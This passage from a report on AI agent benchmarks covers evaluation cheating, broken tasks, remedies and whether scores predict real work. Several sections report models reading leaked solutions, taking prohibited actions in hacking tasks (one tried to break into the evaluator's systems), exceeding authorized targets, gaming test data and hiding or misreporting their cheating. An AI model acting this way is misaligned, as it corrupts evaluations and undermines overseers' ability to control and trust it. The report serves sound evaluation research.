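The rates are higher in some 2026 models. VentureBeat reported in May that the company Datacurve had found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passing by reading the stored solution in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. The solutions were available because the benchmark's containers included each project's full history. A summary of a Datacurve talk on AI Engineer gives the rates of *attempts* to recover answers from these histories as 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. Datacurve has a competing benchmark to promote, but others can easily check the leak.

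An agent that reads the answer in 12% of runs may gain fewer than 12 points, because it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Rerunning the benchmark without the leak gives a better estimate of the gain. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reportedly did this by hiding the project history and restricting network access. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

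*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) examines hacking tasks with explicit limits on what the agent could do. A language model read the trajectories and flagged prohibited or out-of-scope actions. Every model tested attempted some of these actions, which included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. The language model may have missed cases, so the measured rates are lower limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

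One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The agent kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Impossible tasks tend to produce high rates of cheating because an agent has no legitimate way to pass. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

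The table brings these rates together. They are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions differ.

| Source | Model | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | o3 | Passed by copying newer code | 2 of 498 tasks |
| CAISI | o4-mini | Passed the tests without a proper fix | 5 of 498 tasks |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Passed by reading the stored solution | Over 12% of reviewed runs |
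| The Decoder | GPT-5.4 | Attempted to break the rules of hacking tasks | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Exceeded the authorized target on difficult or impossible tasks | 48% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Same test | 0% |

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. But CAISI cites earlier research in which more capable models generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible tasks.

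Frequent cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

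| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which may underestimate the model because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

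### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The new set became a standard part of model announcements, but by February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

That month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, because of the memorized tasks and the tests that reject correct work. (Wang and colleagues misreport the second reason as tests that accept incorrect work.) The two faults reinforce each other. If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem as written. A higher score near the top of the leaderboard may therefore reflect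 better memory of the original fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its researchers had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit found serious faults.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

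If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, the model may have guessed a missing requirement, remembered it or copied it from the project history. The total score does not show which of these happened.

Other evaluators have kept SWE-bench Verified but changed how they run it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes containers with no network access and no project history from after the date of the issue. This stops an agent from looking up the fix but does nothing about memorization. The benchmark can still identify a weak coding agent, but small score differences between the best agents are poor evidence that one is more skilled.

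### Remedies and their costs

Writing tasks privately reduces the risk of memorization. OpenAI gives its benchmark GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but says this approach is resource-intensive. Keeping tasks private also doesn't fix a weak grader. Models still found ways around the grading in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. Outsiders checked the public SWE-bench tasks for errors, but they can't do this with private tasks.

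Another option, used by Datacurve's DeepSWE, is to write new tasks for public projects and never submit the fixes to those projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks across 91 projects, each task with a hand-written checking program that accepts different solutions. Agents work without internet access. With so few tasks, an agent that scores 60% in a single run has a margin of error of about ±9 points, compared with ±4.3 for the 500 tasks of SWE-benchVerified. If the tasks or their solutions enter the training data of later models, the tasks will no longer be new to those models.

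Isolating the grader protects against a different problem and is much easier to do at the design stage. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the flaws that BenchJack had found, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but they cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly vulnerable to new attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which patching the code cannot fix. In the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of repairs brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in WebArena or OSWorld, although a stronger attacker might.

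*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried several safeguards together on agents that had to improve scientific machine-learning models. In a pilot with the original project files, 5 of 12 tasks involved serious gaming, such as reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data. For the main experiment, the researchers kept the test data out of the agent's reach, had a second agent score the submitted model, and had a third inspect the trajectory. The inspecting agents flagged no gaming in any run.

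This is encouraging, especially since inspectors built on three model families caught every known case from the pilot. But the researchers had also repaired unclear instructions and data splits, so we can't tell from the experiment which safeguard made the difference. The preparation took substantial human work. People reproduced each published baseline, and two reviewers checked every task. Three of the benchmarks had no training program, so the researchers had to supply one.

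Isolation can also remove something an agent legitimately needs. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, but o3 used that access to find newer code. An evaluator can install the software in advance or allow only approved download sites. A complete block would make GAIA's tasks impossible because its questions require the open web.

When some access has to remain, evaluators can review the trajectories. Reading them all by hand takes a long time, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it recommends language-model tools to help human reviewers. AISI manually reviews transcripts for its published capability results, but says this slows down the work. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, because the models AISI tested did not reliably report their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time.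 They also often left the prohibited action out of their written reasoning.

A review can also find leaks that the model did not cause. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained test examples in its prompt. They excluded the scaffold's results, but they had already paid for the runs. Reviewing a few trajectories before the full evaluation would have cost less.

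CAISI also recommends setting clear rules in the prompt about what agents may do. Otherwise, a model that avoids a questionable shortcut can score lower than one that takes it. Evaluators should publish the wording of these rules, because METR believes prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

Benchmark designers can test a grader with trial agents before they evaluate real ones. An agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench, but exploiting the flaw in SWE-Lancer requires the agent to act, so designers also need a trial agent that tries to cheat. They should rerun the cheating agent whenever the harness changes or a much more capable model becomes available.

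## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

An agent's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how it would do in a job, even when the agent solves its tasks honestly and the grader makes no mistakes. METR (2026) asks whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. The answer depends on two properties of the benchmark. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, such as software engineering. *Predictive validity* is how well the score predicts performance elsewhere, such as on a company's own code.

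A benchmark can predict how well models will do a job without testing the skills the job requires. Scores on a mathematics exam might predict which models make good airline agents, because models that are good at one thing are often good at others. A sound test of customer service could still be a bad predictor for an airline whose policy is much longer and messier than the benchmark's.

### How often benchmark papers check

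For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 that qualified.

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
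| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggest their design captures what users want. Comparison with a more realistic setting comes closest to predictive validity, but a paper can make that comparison without testing whether scores in one setting predict results in the other. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it omits the newest agent benchmarks and those that companies released without peer review.

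Bean and colleagues cite AgentBench as a benchmark that measures an ability made up of several others, such as recognizing what the user wants and producing structured output. They recommend also measuring these components separately. AgentBench's database score, for example, mixed knowledge of SQL with adherence to a text format.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of psychology's checks for construct validity to AI. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should agree less (*discriminant validity*). If a coding benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with other coding benchmarks, it may be measuring general ability instead of coding.

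A third check is to give the test to people whose skill is already known. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) did this for GAUGE, a benchmark in which agents build financial models to value companies. Twelve senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students each completed three tasks with the same files and required outputs as the agents. The seniors averaged 88.3, the juniors 66.0 and the students 43.2, which is the order a valid test should produce. The best agent scored 53.4, below every senior analyst.

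This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, but it validates the scale only for people. An agent can score 53.4 with different strengths and weaknesses, so it may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

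Epoch graded the work against a rubric listing the qualities it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer versions of the October leaders. None met the employee standard on any task when graded by hand. The table compares the leading models' averages with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

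| Model | Round | Average on Epoch's work | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 |

The two November models are roughly equal on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work, so anyone using the index to choose between them for these tasks would have missed a large difference. But the sample is small. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, a gap of that size could come from just two tasks that one model did well and the other almost entirely failed.

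Hong and colleagues point out that models averaging 65% may be meeting the easier rubric items, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and missing the harder ones, such as turning it into a workable experiment. The score therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who submitted that report would have to redo the experiment, however many other rubric items the report met.

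The models also had trouble with judgment in November. Hong found that on research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own report would not have solved the problem.

Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. A company that normally buys such analyses from contractors could use these models now, although their work falls short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

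The choice of tasks also affects the finding that no model met the standard on any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the set better for tracking progress at the frontier, but the results then understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

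Another test of professional work, GDPx, ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks and GDPx may both measure the work they contain well, but they differ so much in content that neither ranking should decide which model a hospital or a newspaper uses.

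### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

In a 2025 study, METR compared automatic test results with a broader human review of the same code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the project's tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project's main code.

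| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The tests mostly worked, since only one of the four passing patches had a fault in its main function. But they didn't cover the other requirements, such as documentation, which the next person to change the program will need. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the general point that a score provides no evidence about the parts of a work product that nobody checked.

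Four passing patches are too few for a reliable estimate, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. METR addressed both problems in a 2026 study. It asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch they reviewed.

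Maintainers can disagree or change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so an acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

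The adjustment depends on only 47 reviews, so the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about ±13 points, which METR's own margins don't include. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 17 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. Under any plausible baseline, the tests overstate how many patches maintainers would accept, but the size of the gap is less certain than the standard error indicates.

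The reasons for rejection varied by model. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The test scores missed some of these differences:

- Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many issues had moved from failing the tests to failing on quality alone.
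- Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality.
- GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote substantially worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

Three models with almost the same test score therefore differed in a way that matters to anyone who has to maintain their code.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker, since it is not statistically significant at the 5% level and reverses in scikit-learn. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

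METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and the human patches in the comparison had already been revised this way. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

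### Scores that rise together

There is a stronger case for using benchmarks to compare models' general capability. If every benchmark measured only its own peculiarities, a model's score on one would do little to predict its score on another. *PACE* (2026) tested this by predicting scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 questions and problems that involve no agent work. It predicted each model's score with a formula fitted to the other models.

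| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The high correlations suggest that much of the difference between agents reflects general ability, which shows up in many kinds of test. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores were so close that a small error was enough to swap two models in the ranking.

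These results support convergent validity but raise a question about discriminant validity. If 100 short problems can predict most of an agent benchmark's ranking, the ranking is weak evidence of any skill specific to agents, such as recovering from a failed tool call. The short problems can't replace the agent benchmark, though, because they put about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions are least reliable for models with similar scores, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

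*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern across eight agent benchmarks, where using only some of the tasks preserved the ranking of agents better than their absolute scores. It argues that rankings are more defensible because they don't require the benchmark to measure the intended ability reliably. This is true for claims about which agent ranks higher on that benchmark, but claims about which agent would be more useful still require construct validity, because a test of the wrong ability can produce a stable ranking. Ranking also didn't help with the two November models at Epoch, which were nearly tied on the index.

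Epoch's October results do match benchmarks on larger differences between models. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, and Mantell and Stewart report that the best of them trails the leading closed models by six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of the index. Using benchmarks to rule out the weaker models would have been the right choice.

### When scores understate an agent

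Benchmark scores also often understate what agents can do. An unsuitable scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, and faulty reference answers and unclear instructions lowered GPT-5's score on τ-bench's airline tasks. Low token limits can also reduce scores.

Strict tests can also reject good code, although METR found few cases. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found overly strict tests much more often, but it reviewed only tasks that its model kept failing. It also checked whether the tests could reject correct work, whereas METR asked whether maintainers would merge a particular patch, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be too poorly written to merge.

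An all-or-nothing standard can also understate usefulness. None of the 15 patches in METR's 2025 study was ready, but METR estimated that those that passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on these issues. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The patches that passed the tests were therefore closer to completion on average.

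Whether such a patch saves time depends on what else the developer has to do. If reviewing it takes 10 minutes and fixing it takes 26, a 78-minute job takes 36 minutes instead. But METR's reviewers made rough estimates and could see the finished human solution. A developer without that solution would probably need longer to find the faults, and might also spend time writing instructions and waiting for the agent.

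### Comparing scores with results in use

An earlier METR experiment randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' real tasks to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers were slower with AI. This surprised METR, because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark measured agents working alone on issues with existing tests, while the experiment measured people using early-2025 tools in projects they knew well. METR suggests that the slowdown is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers.

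Evidence shows that AI can already do software engineering for AI research and improve a measure that someone else has defined, but it can do much worse on a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one human method for comparison, so a different method could have given a very different percentage.

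To measure predictive validity directly, researchers would record several agents' benchmark scores, put the same agents to work and compare the two rankings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a score designed for this purpose:

PV = α × average result − β × spread on unfamiliar tasks − γ × interquartile range

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of an agent's results. The three weights add up to 1, and researchers would choose them so that the resulting ranking best matches how the agents rank in other evaluations. As an illustration, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An agent with an average of 0.70, a spread of 0.20 and a range of 0.30 would score 0.32. A steadier agent with an average of 0.66, a spread of 0.05 and a range of 0.10 would score 0.37 and rank higher. The formula is still a proposal, and it rests on the prediction that steadier agents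 do better in new conditions, which could be wrong.

Testing whether benchmark scores predict useful work will take many agents. With ten agents, an observed correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and results at work would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the benchmark might be an excellent predictor or a poor one. With 80 independent pairs of scores and work results, the interval would narrow to between 0.70 and 0.87. The sample should also include several agents of similar strength, because a few very weak ones can produce a high correlation even if the benchmark can't distinguish between the best.
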